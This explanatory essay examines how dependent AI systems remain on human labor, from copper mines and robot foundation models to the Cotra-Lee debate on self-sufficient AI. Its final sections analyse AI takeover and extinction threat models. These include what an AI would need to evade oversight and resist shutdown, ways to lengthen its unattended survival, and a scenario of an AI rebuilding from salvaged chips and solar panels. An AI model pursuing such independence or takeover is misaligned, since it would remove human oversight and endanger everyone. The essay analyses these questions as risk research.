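If the ore contains 0.6 percent copper and the plants recover 85 percent of it, producing half a million tons of copper requires about 98 million tons of ore. If miners also move two tons of waste rock for each ton of ore, the total is about 294 million tons a year, enough to keep around 100 of the 220-ton trucks busy every day. Copper mines are therefore buying driverless trucks. Anglo American planned a fleet of 27 at Quellaveco in Peru, according to Mining Technology, and BHP has been replacing the trucks at Escondida in Chile with models that can drive themselves.

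| Stage | What machines do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | Drill holes and haul rock at some sites | Load explosives, operate most excavators and repair machines |
| Crushing and grinding | Adjust speed and the flow of ore | Replace worn plates and clear blockages |
| Flotation, which uses bubbles to separate copper minerals | Measure the mixture and add chemicals | Repair pumps and supply chemicals |
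| Smelting, to about 99 percent copper | Control heat, air and feed | Open and plug furnaces, remove hardened material and rebuild linings |
| Electrolytic refining, to about 99.99 percent | Move metal plates and strip copper from them | Find short circuits and replace damaged plates |
| Making rod and wire | Cast, roll and draw the metal | Change worn tools and rethread broken wire |

Mariana Minerals wants to automate all mining and processing at its Copper One mine, which could test how far automation can go. The company has bought an automatic drill from Sandvik and will try Dyno Nobel's blasting system. If it succeeds, the number of people who maintain the refinery will be a better measure of how far automation has gone than the number who drive trucks.

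### Deployment grades

The "probably no robot" grades are tentative, because mining companies publish much more about haulage than about repairs.

| Task | Deployment grade | Main evidence or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Hauling ore by train | Routine use without people on site | Rio Tinto's railway |
| Hauling rock by truck in an open pit | Routine use with people on hand | Controllers are far away, but people operate most excavators |
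| Drilling blast holes | Routine use with people on hand | Some rigs need an operator to move them |
| Loading rock underground | Routine use with people on hand | One operator supervises up to three loaders |
| Inserting tunnel bolts | Routine use with people on hand | An operator usually sits in the cab |
| Stripping refined copper from plates | Routine use with people on hand | Identical plates in a fixed layout |
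| Charging blast holes | Pilot | Tests at Garpenberg and Kittilä |
| Plugging in electric haul trucks | Demonstration | Fortescue's adapted robot arms |
| Replacing conveyor rollers | Demonstration | Suppliers' prototypes |
| Changing haul-truck tires | Probably no robot | Very heavy parts and few changes per site |
| Repairing trucks and crushers | Probably no robot | Heavy parts and many kinds of fault |
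| Rebuilding a furnace lining | Probably no robot | Remote-controlled machines remove old bricks, but people fit new ones |

### Where the stack ends

A fully automated copper mine would still need tires, lubricants, explosives and flotation chemicals. Large mining tires contain a lot of natural rubber, which workers collect by cutting the bark of rubber trees, mostly by hand and on small farms. In the debate with Lee, Collier asked how anyone could automate "all the many thousands of component parts".

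Economists can measure a supply chain without deciding where it ends. In input-output analysis, d is the output that buyers want, and A is a table of what each industry buys from the others per dollar of its own output. Total production, x, is then

x = d + Ad + A²d + A³d + …

If d is a server, Ad is what the server maker buys, A²d is what its suppliers buy, and so on. Suppose every industry spends 50 cents on inputs for each dollar of output. A one-dollar purchase then leads to $1 + $0.50 + $0.25 + …, or $2 of production. The first five terms add up to $1.94, or 97 percent of the total.

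A few rounds of suppliers are therefore enough for a rough count of the money or workers in the AI production stack. An account of everything the stack depends on has to go further, because the last 3 percent might include the only seal that fits a certain pump. If 99 percent of ASML's 5,100 suppliers ran without people, 51 would still need workers.

Minor inputs attract little automation because, as with power-line repair, a robot maker would have too few customers. For example, many chips depend on the metal gallium, but the world produces less than 1,000 tons of it a year, mostly as a by-product of aluminum refining. An equipment maker that automated every gallium plant would have only a handful of customers. China controls 80 to 90 percent of gallium refining, and data centers could account for more than a tenth of demand by 2030, according to Van de Graaf.

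One exception is the fully automated detonator factory that, according to GeoDrilling International, Dyno Nobel opened in Australia in 2024. Detonators are a minor input, but they are dangerous to make and a factory produces large numbers of identical ones.

Cotra replied to Collier that general-purpose robots would do most of this work. She places self-driving cars between factory robots and general-purpose ones, because they handle varied situations but can only drive. Driverless haul trucks fit the same description.

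If Cotra is right, nobody would have to develop a robot specifically for gallium plants or tire changes. A plant could buy a mass-produced robot and then pay only to teach it the local job. She thinks robots' cognitive abilities are more likely to be the bottleneck than their bodies, so better AI could make the same machines useful to many small suppliers at once.

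## Whether skills learned in warehouses and homes carry over to repair work

A technician who replaces a pump has to grip, unscrew, pull, wipe, lift and plug in. Cooking and cleaning involve many of the same movements. If one robot model could learn these movements from chores and recombine them, it might also be able to do repairs. It would then hardly matter that so few firms sell repair robots, because households and warehouses would pay for most of the training.

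Infobae's *Los robots tendrán un impacto económico asombroso* (2026), a Spanish version of an editorial in The Economist, gives reasons to take seriously the idea that skills learned in warehouses and homes could carry over to repair work. It says robotics is starting to benefit from the same scaling laws as language models, which improve steadily with more data and computing power. By one measure, language models' ability to control robots doubles every two months. Experts also estimate that the first million humanoids could reach American homes in 5 to 15 years.

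A million household robots working two hours a day could record 730 million hours of work a year. By comparison, the startup Generalist trained its GEN-1 robot model on half a million hours of real-world data, according to The Robot Report. Household robots could therefore make training data far less scarce, but most of the new data would be about housework.

### How a robot model turns images into movements

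Many of the new systems are vision-language-action models. Developers take a model that has already learned from images and text, then train it on recordings of robots at work. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe one from the American startup Physical Intelligence. It controls a robot in a short loop:

1. The model receives current and recent images from up to four cameras, the positions of the robot's joints, and a written instruction such as "pick up the peeler".
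2. A large neural network combines these inputs.
3. A smaller network starts with random numbers and refines them in five passes into the next 50 movement commands.
4. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, and the loop starts again with new images. Most of the robots take 50 commands a second, so the model revises its plan two or three times a second.

During training, developers adjust the model to maximize the average of

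log π(a | o, c)

over all the recordings. Here a is the movement in the recording, o is what the cameras and joint sensors registered just before it, and c is the instruction. π is the probability that the model assigns to the movement. In effect, the model learns to imitate the recordings.

A model trained on recordings of robot tasks would otherwise learn to imitate the mistakes in them, so Physical Intelligence labels the recordings by speed, quality and whether anything went wrong. When the robot is working, its instructions specify the highest quality and no mistakes. The model's inputs include no touch measurements, and the robots have simple two-finger grippers.

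General language models can control robots too. An Economist article republished by the Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, can teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a robotic arm, though OpenAI did not design it for physical work. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) describes tests of Astra on 42 robot tasks, with a default limit of 100 calls to the model per attempt. With so few calls, a language model is probably better at choosing the next step than at correcting a slipping grip.

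### Tests on unfamiliar tasks

In April 2025, *π0.5* reported tests of an earlier Physical Intelligence model in three homes that were not in its training data. The robots consistently managed simple jobs, such as putting dishes in the sink and clothes in a laundry basket, but these kinds of task were fairly ordinary.

Developers have since tested less familiar tasks. The table combines results for π0.7 with results from Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026) and from NVIDIA's account of S1, a model from the startup Skild AI. The developers ran all of these tests themselves.

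| Model | What was unfamiliar | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7 | Tasks, or combinations of task and robot, missing from the training data | 60–80 percent, compared with often over 90 percent on familiar tasks |
| π0.7 | Folding shirts with a pair of industrial arms | 80 percent, compared with 80.6 percent for experts steering the same arms |
| GEN-1.5 | Ten short tasks, such as twisting the lid off a jar | 59 percent after one demonstration, 83 percent after brief training on about 50 |
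| S1 | Tasks of up to ten minutes with many steps | About 66 percent at each step, compared with 9 percent for a similar system |

The shirt-folding result is the best evidence that skills can carry over from household to industrial robots. Physical Intelligence had recorded most of its folding data on light, inexpensive arms and none on the heavier UR5e arms used in this test. The model adapted by gripping the cloth from directly above, which suited the larger arms better. Lam's Dextro, which maintains etch tools in chip factories, uses the same type of arm.

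Ai and colleagues also found that the variety of chores matters. They retrained the model without the most varied fifth of its robot data, and its performance on unfamiliar tasks fell substantially. Removing a random fifth did much less harm. We would expect this if each new kind of chore makes the next one easier to learn.

Asking the robot to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer would not have worked, because the job had several stages and could take up to five minutes. But the robot could do such long tasks when a person talked it through them, with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The researchers then used these instructions to train a model that coached the robot about as well as the person did. A repair manual or a language model could perhaps provide the instructions for a repair in the same way.

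None of the tasks in the table is a repair, however. Ai and colleagues also acknowledge that their dataset is so large that they can't be sure which tasks are new to the model. Generalist's GEN-1 has come closer to repair work. RoboHorizon's *Generalist's GEN-1 Brain Hits 99% Success, 3x Speed* (2026) relays the company's claim that GEN-1 serviced a robot vacuum more than 200 times in a row, with a 99 percent success rate. The reliability is impressive, but the robot was repeating one procedure, while a repair technician may face a different fault each time.

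Independent tests are still small. *RoboDojo* (2026) compares ten models on 18 real-world tasks, with ten attempts per task. A model that succeeds in eight of ten attempts could have a true success rate from about 45 to 97 percent. To show with reasonable confidence that a robot fails less than once in 100 attempts, a tester would need about 300 successes in a row. *RoboColosseum* (2026), a newer benchmark that links test sites in different places, describes reliability under real working conditions as a fundamental challenge.

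### Twenty steps in a row

High reliability matters because most repairs have many steps. If a job has 20 steps and a robot has a 99 percent chance of succeeding at each, its chance of completing the whole job is

0.99^20 ≈ 82 percent

| Success at each step | Success at all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 66 percent | About 1 in 4,000 |
| 90 percent | 12 percent |
| 99 percent | 82 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 98 percent |

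At S1's success rate, a robot would almost never finish a job. To finish 99 percent of its jobs, it could fail at no more than one step in 2,000.

The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that the robot gets one try at each step. A second try helps a lot if the robot notices its mistake and has done no damage. In the 99 percent case, if the robot could retry each failed step once with the same odds, it would complete 99.8 percent of its jobs. If half of the failures couldn't be retried because they went unnoticed or broke something, it would complete only about 90 percent.

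Mistakes in household chores tend to be easy to fix, because a robot can pick up a dropped sock. In repair work, stripping a bolt's thread or bending a connector pin creates a second repair, so even a fairly good robot would need human backup. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips might need 20 physical repairs a day, and a robot that completed 82 percent of them would leave three or four for a person.

### Touch and hands

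The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose companies have built robots from the Roomba vacuum to factory arms, doubts that current methods will produce skilled hands at all. In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he points out that the hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, with around 1,000 at each fingertip. He describes an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden in which a woman picked up a match and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

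Brooks's main argument is that robots lack data about touch. Speech recognition and image labeling systems were trained on recordings that engineers had spent decades finding ways to capture and process, but nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch. Figure and Tesla train their humanoids largely on videos of people at work, which show how hands move but not what they feel. Brooks therefore thinks the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

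The woman in the experiment did light the match without feeling in her fingertips, although she could still sense forces through her muscles and the rest of her hand. A robot that takes four times as long as a person may still be useful if it is cheap and eventually succeeds. π0.7 can make espresso, build boxes and peel vegetables with cameras, joint sensors and two-finger grippers, so it seems robots can do more with vision than Brooks's argument suggests.

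Vision is less useful for many repairs, because the technician's hand or a bundle of cables hides the part. In Analog Devices' tests with fiber connectors, removing one of two cameras cut the success rate by more than half. A person can feel a hidden connector click into place, but a robot needs another way to check, such as a force sensor in its wrist or an electrical test of the connection.

Such substitutes already work for some tasks. For example, a powered wrench can measure a bolt's tightness more precisely than a hand can. In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Collier mentioned the argument that robots might supplement pressure sensors with other kinds, much as self-driving cars supplement cameras with radar and laser distance sensors. Instruments are most useful when engineers know in advance what to measure, as they do for planned maintenance.

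The best robot hands now match or surpass the dexterity of human hands, according to the Hindustan Times article, but Ludovic Righetti, who runs a robotics laboratory at New York University, says they are still much less sensitive. People can easily find a single grain of sand by touch. Handley (2026), in *Crean una mano robótica con 25 articulaciones capaz de manipular uvas*, reports that 1X's new hand has touch sensors and 25 degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move. It has handled grapes and wine glasses in demonstrations, but its autonomy in uncontrolled settings is unproven.

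Dexterous hands also have to withstand the work. Brooks wrote that nobody had made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use. Elon Musk told investors that designing the hand and forearm of Tesla's Optimus humanoid was "an incredibly difficult engineering challenge," according to Axios' *Why a humanoid robot isn't ready to take your job* (2026). The forearm was the part that failed most often in Figure's robots at BMW's plant, even though the robots only loaded sheet metal.

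### Strength, weather and unfamiliar faults

Household sales would pay for only some of the hardware that repair needs. A robot strong enough for heavy labor can injure people nearby, so 1X makes its home robot light and soft. A robot that repairs pumps needs more force. The control software might transfer to a stronger body, as it did in the shirt-folding test, but someone would still have to design and build that body.

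Outdoor work adds dust, rain and vibration. *RoboLab* (2026) found in simulated tests that success rates were highly sensitive to small shifts in the position of a robot's wrist camera. Riding in a truck to a power line or bumping its arm inside a machine could shift a robot's camera, and the robot would need to detect the shift and correct for it.

Humanoid robots can overheat even indoors. Unitree's G1, one of the most common humanoids, can work for 5 to 15 minutes before it has to stop for ten, according to an analyst quoted in Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026). That means it works between a third and three-fifths of the time. The G1 is cheap, and better cooling or more expensive motors may help. A robot that stays in place on wheels or a rail also avoids much of the strain on a walking robot's legs.

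Rare faults pose a different problem. Physical Intelligence taught a robot to turn a sock inside out with 176 successful examples, or about eight hours of data. The task came from a challenge by the roboticist Benjie Holson, who listed 15 tasks that are mostly easy for an eight-year-old. Physical Intelligence demonstrated ten of them within four months, but its robot succeeded only 52 percent of the time and usually took 4 to 10 times as long as a person.

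A fault that occurs once every few years will never provide 176 examples. This is less of an obstacle for GEN-1.5 and S1, which can learn from a single demonstration. But to demonstrate the repair, someone must already know how to do it. Small differences between tasks might also matter. Generalist's chief executive, Pete Florence, gave Understanding AI the example of a robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zipper and then gets one with buckles. It is unclear whether current robots could handle the change, and industrial equipment has many more kinds of fastener.

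Many repairs also take hours, while the best demonstrations last minutes. Physical Intelligence's most recent model can keep a text summary of up to 15 minutes of its work. Theophile Gervet, president of the robotics startup Genesis AI, told Understanding AI that he isn't worried, because he expects general-purpose AI companies to solve long-term planning. Robotics firms would then need to supply only skills that last five or ten minutes.

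Understanding AI replies that planning and movement may be hard to separate, since people often change their plans because of what they learn partway through a job. When diagnosing a fault, for example, a mechanic who feels that a shaft turns too stiffly may decide to replace the bearing instead of the motor. A planning model could make the same decision, but only if the robot measures and reports the stiffness.

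### From one success to years of work

Brooks has written that a new technology rarely reaches working robots within ten years of its first laboratory demonstration. One reason is that some faults appear only after long use. A few of Agility's humanoids began to fall over when they crouched but worked normally once they stood up. Engineers eventually found that, after thousands of steps, a circuit board in the leg had flexed enough for crouching to disconnect a cable.

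Early humanoid deployments are less than half as efficient as human workers, measured by speed, reliability and sustained output, according to industry research cited in PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robots Are Falling Short on Efficiency*. The purchase price has historically been well under half the total cost of putting a robot to work, so falling humanoid prices reduce only part of that cost. Models that need less setup would reduce the rest.

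Understanding AI compares today's robots to self-driving cars around 2015. In 2015, the head of Google's self-driving project said he was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son would never need a driver's license. A decade later, Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, operates in only 11 cities. Better general-purpose models could shorten a similar delay for robots, but they won't show how a circuit board behaves after a year of bending.

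Some delays would matter less at a site without people. Agility, for example, would not need to fence off its humanoids there. A robot that works slowly or has to stop often could also be good enough for an AI system with no people to do the work, even if no business would buy it.

### One person per site

Even if robots do 99 percent of the work at a site, an unpredictable task may still come up that only a person can do. Staffing one post around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, so 10,000 remote sites with one post each would need 42,000 people, not counting vacations or sick leave. The total depends on the number of sites and hardly at all on how much of the work robots do.

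If nearby sites shared crews, with each crew covering ten sites, 4,200 people would be enough, but they would need time to travel. A data center that has lost its cooling can't wait a day for a repair, though a mine with a worn conveyor roller can.

Teleoperation would reduce the number further. If each of the 10,000 sites had one robot that needed an operator's help 1 percent of the time, an average of 100 robots would need help at once. If their problems were independent, 130 operators on duty would almost always be enough, and staffing those positions around the clock would take about 550 people. Some firms already use workers in low-wage countries to oversee small fleets of delivery robots. Remote operation also provides recordings of the situations that the robots could not handle, so the need for help could shrink over time.

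Lanzi (2026) reports in *El 10% de la fuerza laboral será robots* that TGN, an Argentine gas pipeline operator, has selected 33 field tasks as candidates for teleoperated humanoid robots.

But an operator can do only what the robot's body allows. Most operators get little or no sense of touch through the controls, and none can steer a robot whose motor has burned out. A storm could also damage hundreds of sites at once and cut the connections that operators use to reach them. A robot sent to repair a fiber-optic cable would need a radio or satellite link, because the broken cable might be its usual connection. Teleoperation therefore replaces much of a site's remaining staff, but someone, or another robot, must still go there occasionally.

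### Where Cotra and Lee disagree

These limits help explain why Cotra and Lee have such different forecasts for self-sufficient AI. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not arrive within ten years. Lee puts the chance that it arrives within 20 years at less than 10 percent. His median forecast is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

Cotra expects companies to automate physical work and software in parallel while AI becomes much more intelligent. She suspects the main obstacle for robots, as for self-driving cars, is the AI that controls them rather than the hardware. Manufacturers already make thousands of humanoids a year, so a sufficiently capable AI would have many robots to control.

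Lee thinks current robot bodies have two serious shortcomings. Their hands are much worse than human hands, and the bodies as a whole aren't efficient or durable enough and are too hard to repair. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two and need repair after a few days, he says, while a human body can work for decades. He also doubts that ordinary manufacturing can reproduce some advantages of living tissue, such as a cut finger's ability to heal.

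If a skilled person controlling a robot remotely succeeds at a task where its software fails, the robot's hardware is good enough for that task. In 2024, Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at a public event, apparently under remote control, so their hardware was already adequate for simple bartending, which supports Cotra. In the shirt-folding test, however, the experts controlling the robot failed about as often as its software, even though most adults can fold a shirt by hand. The experts were new to those robot arms and would probably have improved with practice, but the result suggests that better software alone would not have closed the whole gap between the robot and a person folding by hand.

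RoboDojo also uses expert operators, each with more than 1,500 hours of experience, as its standard of human performance. Similar tests on a pump or a server rack would be more informative about repair than further tests on laundry.

Cotra asked whether, if robot production were clearly doubling every year, it would be justified to extrapolate to the number of robots that self-sufficient AI needs. Lee agreed that manufacturing growth is fairly predictable once it begins. He estimates that going from a working prototype with human abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable robots would take 10 to 20 years. If makers shipped 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and doubled their output every year, they would reach a total of 100 million in 2036 and a billion around 2040, which is consistent with Lee's estimate. The two disagree mainly about whether today's humanoids are good enough for those 10 to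 20 years to have begun.

Lee worries about a robot that works for a week and then must return to the factory because an elbow motor has worn out. That would ruin the business case, but it would not necessarily prevent self-sufficiency. If robots needed ten hours of repair for every 100 hours of work, and other robots did the repairs, they would spend a tenth of their working time repairing one another. Lee accepts that AI systems could manage with such fragile robots if they needed only a thousand. If they needed millions, making replacement motors would be a large industry that also needed robots.

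Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics laboratory Pantograph, predicts that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself, according to the Hindustan Times. That would be an important step, but other factories would still have to make the motors, chips and batteries.

**The last 1 percent.** Lee expects people to keep working alongside specialized machines. Cotra asked whether thousands of people might then be enough to sustain a large population of AI systems, with millions of robots doing the rest. Lee thought not, because the remaining tasks are scattered across too many places. The example supports Lee, since it needs 42,000 people for 10,000 sites, a modest number of sites for the whole AI production stack. But teleoperation and shared crews could bring the number of people down to thousands, which would support Cotra's suggestion.

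Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, predicts that by April 2028 two-legged robots will start doing useful work "in partnership with human tradespeople", according to UnHerd's *Why people hate humanoid robots* (2026). That would be quick progress, but Lee also expects a partnership. In 2025 Clark was more skeptical of humanoids, partly because an Amazon warehouse system got good results from hardware built for a few specific tasks. He added that truly general intelligence would remove some of the flaws of humanoids.

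Cotra also thinks very intelligent AI systems might do without ordinary robots by directing laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that a smart enough AI would probably find some such technology, but thinks it could take decades. Evidence about humanoids has little bearing on this possibility, so Cotra's date could be right even if she is wrong about robots.

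### What would change their minds

Cotra would push her robot forecast to a later date if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next couple of years, or if robots did not take over more of the AI production stack. She also wants to know why robots lack good hands. If $100 million would buy a great robot hand, the obstacle is a lack of demand, but if nobody knows how to build one, robot bodies are a more serious bottleneck than she thinks.

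Lee would move toward an earlier date if humanoids became cheaper, more capable, easier to repair and more numerous faster than he expects. They wouldn't need excellent hands, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs. If robotics advanced rapidly but there were very few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people will keep an essential role. Cotra puts less weight on the robot's shape, since specialized machines could also reduce the number of people that AI needs.

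The results from 2026 are evidence against stagnation. Within about a year, developers went from robots that do familiar chores in new homes to robots that can learn an unfamiliar task from one demonstration. Humanoid shipments are also growing quickly, which Lee said would happen if he were wrong, but most of the robots go to entertainment, research and data collection. His other measure, repairability, is harder for outsiders to judge. Records of how many hours working humanoids run between repairs, and who repairs them, would be better evidence than shipment numbers.

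## What the remaining gaps mean for AI's dependence on people

If everyone died tomorrow, today's robots could not restring a fallen power line, service an etch chamber from start to finish or overhaul a turbine. Most AI systems would probably lose their electricity within weeks, and chip production would stop. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, published an essay arguing that an AI that killed all humans might therefore doom itself.

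### The argument from dependence

The essay responds to Yudkowsky, who in 2022 compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everyone on Earth falling over dead in the same second. The author replies that both sides can lose a conflict, and argues as follows:

1. AI systems need electricity. People run the power plants and make and install the parts that the grid needs.
2. AI systems need chips. GPUs last about five to seven years, and making new ones takes a chain of specialized companies around the world. Much of the necessary knowledge is in their engineers' heads.
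3. An AI that killed these people would destroy the system that sustains it.
4. The AI might be able to do all their work itself, but it couldn't be confident of that without trying. If it killed everyone first, it would be gambling its future on untested skills.
5. An AI with long-term goals has to survive to pursue them, so it has a strong reason not to take this gamble.

The description of AI's dependence on people is accurate today, although five to seven years is closer to how long companies keep GPUs than to how long the chips can work. The point about untested skills will matter longest, because it would apply even if an AI had excellent robots.

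One of four objections is that an AI could work out how to do everything by itself. It might, but only practice would prove it. Robots with hands as good as ours would greatly reduce the risk to the AI without removing it, since most people have capable hands and still find particular skills hard to learn.

If the AI practiced first, people would be more likely to notice. The author thinks it is much easier to tell whether an AI is making chips or maintaining its own power grid than whether it is deceiving people about its goals. People might even ask for such a test, for example by asking an AI to design self-copying spacecraft, a request the author considers obviously dangerous.

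Another objection is that the AI could get skilled people to work for it until it had learned their skills. The author replies that the AI would need all the relevant people, who are spread around the world, and that recruiting them all would be much harder than winning over a small, selected group.

Finally, an AI might not care whether it survives. The author isn't sure that it would have long-term goals, but thinks that an AI without them would have less reason to seize resources and kill everyone. The author admits that such an AI might still do so, since some people commit murder-suicide.

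A commenter on the AI Impacts essay agrees that an AI would need people for more than zero days and finds the question of how many more interesting. But the commenter complains that the author never tries to solve these problems from the AI's point of view, and so overlooks "obvious partial mitigations." The commenter suggests imagining a person with as much influence as people might soon give an AI, such as the chief financial officer of a medium-sized technology company, and asking whether that person could make it easier for an AI to keep running without humans.

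The commenter gives no examples, but a company can have good commercial reasons to install solar panels and batteries beside its data center, keep more spare servers and buy racks that robots can service.

We can state the disagreement more precisely in terms of time. For each essential task, let b be how long the AI could last with nobody doing it, and let t be how long the AI would need to start doing it itself. The AI survives only if

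t < b

for every essential task. The commenter's partial remedies increase b. A data center's backup generators might run for two days, whereas solar panels can work for decades, which would give an AI far longer to learn to repair its electrical equipment. But an AI with plenty of power and spare chips could still shut down because it couldn't fix a cooling pump in time. The commenter is right that the author overstates some of the difficulties, but a single unsolved task could be enough to make the author's conclusion true.

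Readers of a copy of the essay on the forum LessWrong, *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* ("TAI" means transformative AI), raised a different objection. One argued that an AI able to kill everyone at once would presumably have secured its independence already, or would at least foresee the problem. This is plausible for a very capable AI, and it suggests that dependence affects when such an AI could act more than whether it ever would.

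Another reader worried about a much weaker system that does enormous damage without thinking through the consequences, then needs maintenance that nobody is available to provide. Dependence on people would not deter such a system, because it would not recognize that dependence.

### Extinction, takeover and delay

People who point to the gaps in automation may mean that the gaps prevent AI from causing human extinction, that they prevent it from taking over, or that they only delay one or both. These claims are easy to confuse, but the evidence for them is very different.

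If an AI controlled the world's major governments and companies while people still repaired its power lines and chip factories, it would have a strong reason not to kill everyone, because it would soon shut down without them. The remaining gaps in robotics would then have prevented extinction but not takeover. Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could keep robust control while depending on people in this way. Human rulers have likewise always depended on farmers and builders whose work they could not have done themselves.

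AI's dependence on people gives workers some power. When Cotra and Lee discussed a society in which an AI directs people through earpieces, Lee said he didn't think people would put up with it. Line crews, for example, might refuse to repair the lines that supply a data center. But they would have to act together, and the same lines might supply their own homes and hospitals. The need for workers therefore makes a takeover harder but not impossible.

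Today's AI systems also lack abilities that matter more for a takeover than manual skill. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. According to the article, AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. An AI could improve at all of these while robots remained poor at repairs.

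The gaps are better evidence against extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, lists four things an AI would need to wipe out humanity: the objective of doing so, control over the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to carry on without human support. His team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing. The AI would need the last one because it would have to keep acting after society began to collapse.

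Vermeer's point partly covers the murder-suicide case that AI Impacts leaves open. An AI that didn't care about surviving would still have to last long enough to finish the killing. How much this protects people depends on how long the AI's equipment would work unattended.

The remaining gaps may be less valuable if they prevent extinction but not AI takeover. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt expects that a takeover by misaligned AI systems, whose goals conflict with human ones, would kill large fractions of people, but he thinks extinction is unlikely. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, partly because people would fight back. Greenblatt also argues that whether a takeover has a 10 percent or 90 percent chance of causing extinction probably shouldn't change people's actions much. If Greenblatt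 is right about this, it matters much more whether the gaps prevent takeover.

The claim that the gaps only delay extinction depends on what happens after a takeover. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, Existential Risk Observatory's reply to Vermeer's team, argues that people who lost control would probably never regain it, so an AI could have billions of years to carry out its plans. Even a 50-year wait for self-sufficiency, Lee's median forecast, would be short by comparison.

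*One does not simply replace the humans*, a LessWrong post with an argument similar to that of AI Impacts, is more hopeful about the delay. It argues that an AI would need a long time to replace the people who run its infrastructure, and that other AI systems would develop in the meantime. The author expects some of these to defend humans. One reader replied that pitting hostile AI systems against each other would not produce a trustworthy one, and that a hostile AI would cooperate with people until it no longer needed them. Another was also not much reassured, because people could be disempowered for a while before they died, but agreed that a delay would give people more time.

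If people are still in control, they can use those extra years to make AI safer or to restrict it. After an AI takeover, they might have few ways to use the time.

### How many people AI needs

Cotra's milestone of self-sufficient AI allows no human workers. In the debate, she said that weaker milestones, based on how many people AI needs and how skilled they must be, will probably be more directly relevant to policy.

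Cotra and Lee estimate that AI needs tens of millions of people today, but neither showed how to calculate the number. Cotra said it really matters whether the number is a million, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. As long as AI needs tens of millions of people, an AI that took over would have to keep much of an industrial society working. Once it needs only thousands or hundreds, a small number of willing or coerced people might be enough. That would greatly weaken AI Impacts' reply that all the relevant people would be hard to win over.

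Reducing the number of people AI needs to the thousands would take far more automation than Lee expects. If AI needs 30 million people today and robots and software took over 95 to 99 percent of their work, it would still need between 1.5 million and 300,000. Getting to 3,000 would require automating 99.99 percent. The AI production stack would probably also grow. If it grew tenfold, it would need 3 million people even with 99 percent automation. Lee expects companies to scale up production around the people who remain, so the total might fall slowly even as each chip requires much less labor.

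The number also depends on how one counts. Consider a copper mine with 400 workers that sells 5 percent of its output for use in data centers. An economist might attribute 20 of those jobs to AI, but 20 people could not run the mine. If it produced only the copper for data centers, it would need fewer truck drivers but still some mechanics, electricians and people to handle explosives, perhaps 100 workers in total. Until someone maps the stack in this much detail, the guess of tens of millions could be far too high or far too low.

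The skill a job requires affects how much power each worker has. AI currently depends on experts whom nobody could quickly replace, such as the engineers who service ASML's lithography machines. An AI that could guide almost anyone through the work would have many more potential workers to choose from. Each worker would have less influence, even if the work still required the same number of people.

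AI could come to need less skill from people long before it needs fewer people. In a debate with Cotra, Lee doubted that 1,000 people could sustain a society even with an AI directing them, and thought it would take tens of millions.

### Starting again from salvaged parts

An AI might need to sustain much less hardware than today's AI systems use. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, expects a new kind of AI that learns more like a human brain than a language model does and needs very little computing power. He estimates that it would take two years at most to go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent, or far more capable than any human. He expects this to happen in a world not wildly different from today's, so robots might have automated little more of the AI production stack by then than they have now.

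In an exchange under the post, he asked a skeptical reader to suppose that everyone dies at once. One AI remains, as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on a chip connected to a solar panel and controlling two teleoperated robots. Whenever the robots salvage another chip and panel, the AI can run another copy of itself, and the robots can build more robots from salvaged parts. He pointed out that solar panels can last 30 years and chips reportedly last for decades. The AI would take good care of its chips, and there would be hundreds of millions more in homes and data centers.

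He accepted that the AI would need a long time to make its own chips, but thought a minimal chip industry could be much simpler than today's, which companies have optimized for cost. One alternative to ASML's most advanced machines is electron-beam lithography, which draws fine patterns with a beam of electrons. It is too slow for mass production, but an AI could run millions of the simpler machines at once. This would simplify only lithography, and the AI would still need pure silicon and machines to etch and coat the wafers.

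The reader replied that the grid would collapse within days and generators would break within weeks or months, so the AI would have no electricity for its building projects. The robots and chips also depend on modern industry. The reader thought that an AI that took over without first automating the economy might be unable to keep producing robots for 300 to 3,000 years or more.

Part of this disagreement came from a misunderstanding. The reader hadn't realized that the AI in the example ran on solar power without a grid connection. Given that assumption, the reader agreed that the AI could rebuild supply chains, though painfully and slowly.

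| | Assumptions behind the small start | Assumptions behind failure within weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | About one chip for each human-level AI | Large data centers, at least at first |
| Electricity | Solar panels without a grid connection | The grid and its power plants |
| Parts | Salvage from existing equipment | New parts from working supply chains |
| Robots | A few that can repair and build others | Robots that wear out without outside industry |
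| Time to recover | As long as the panels and chips last | Days to months |

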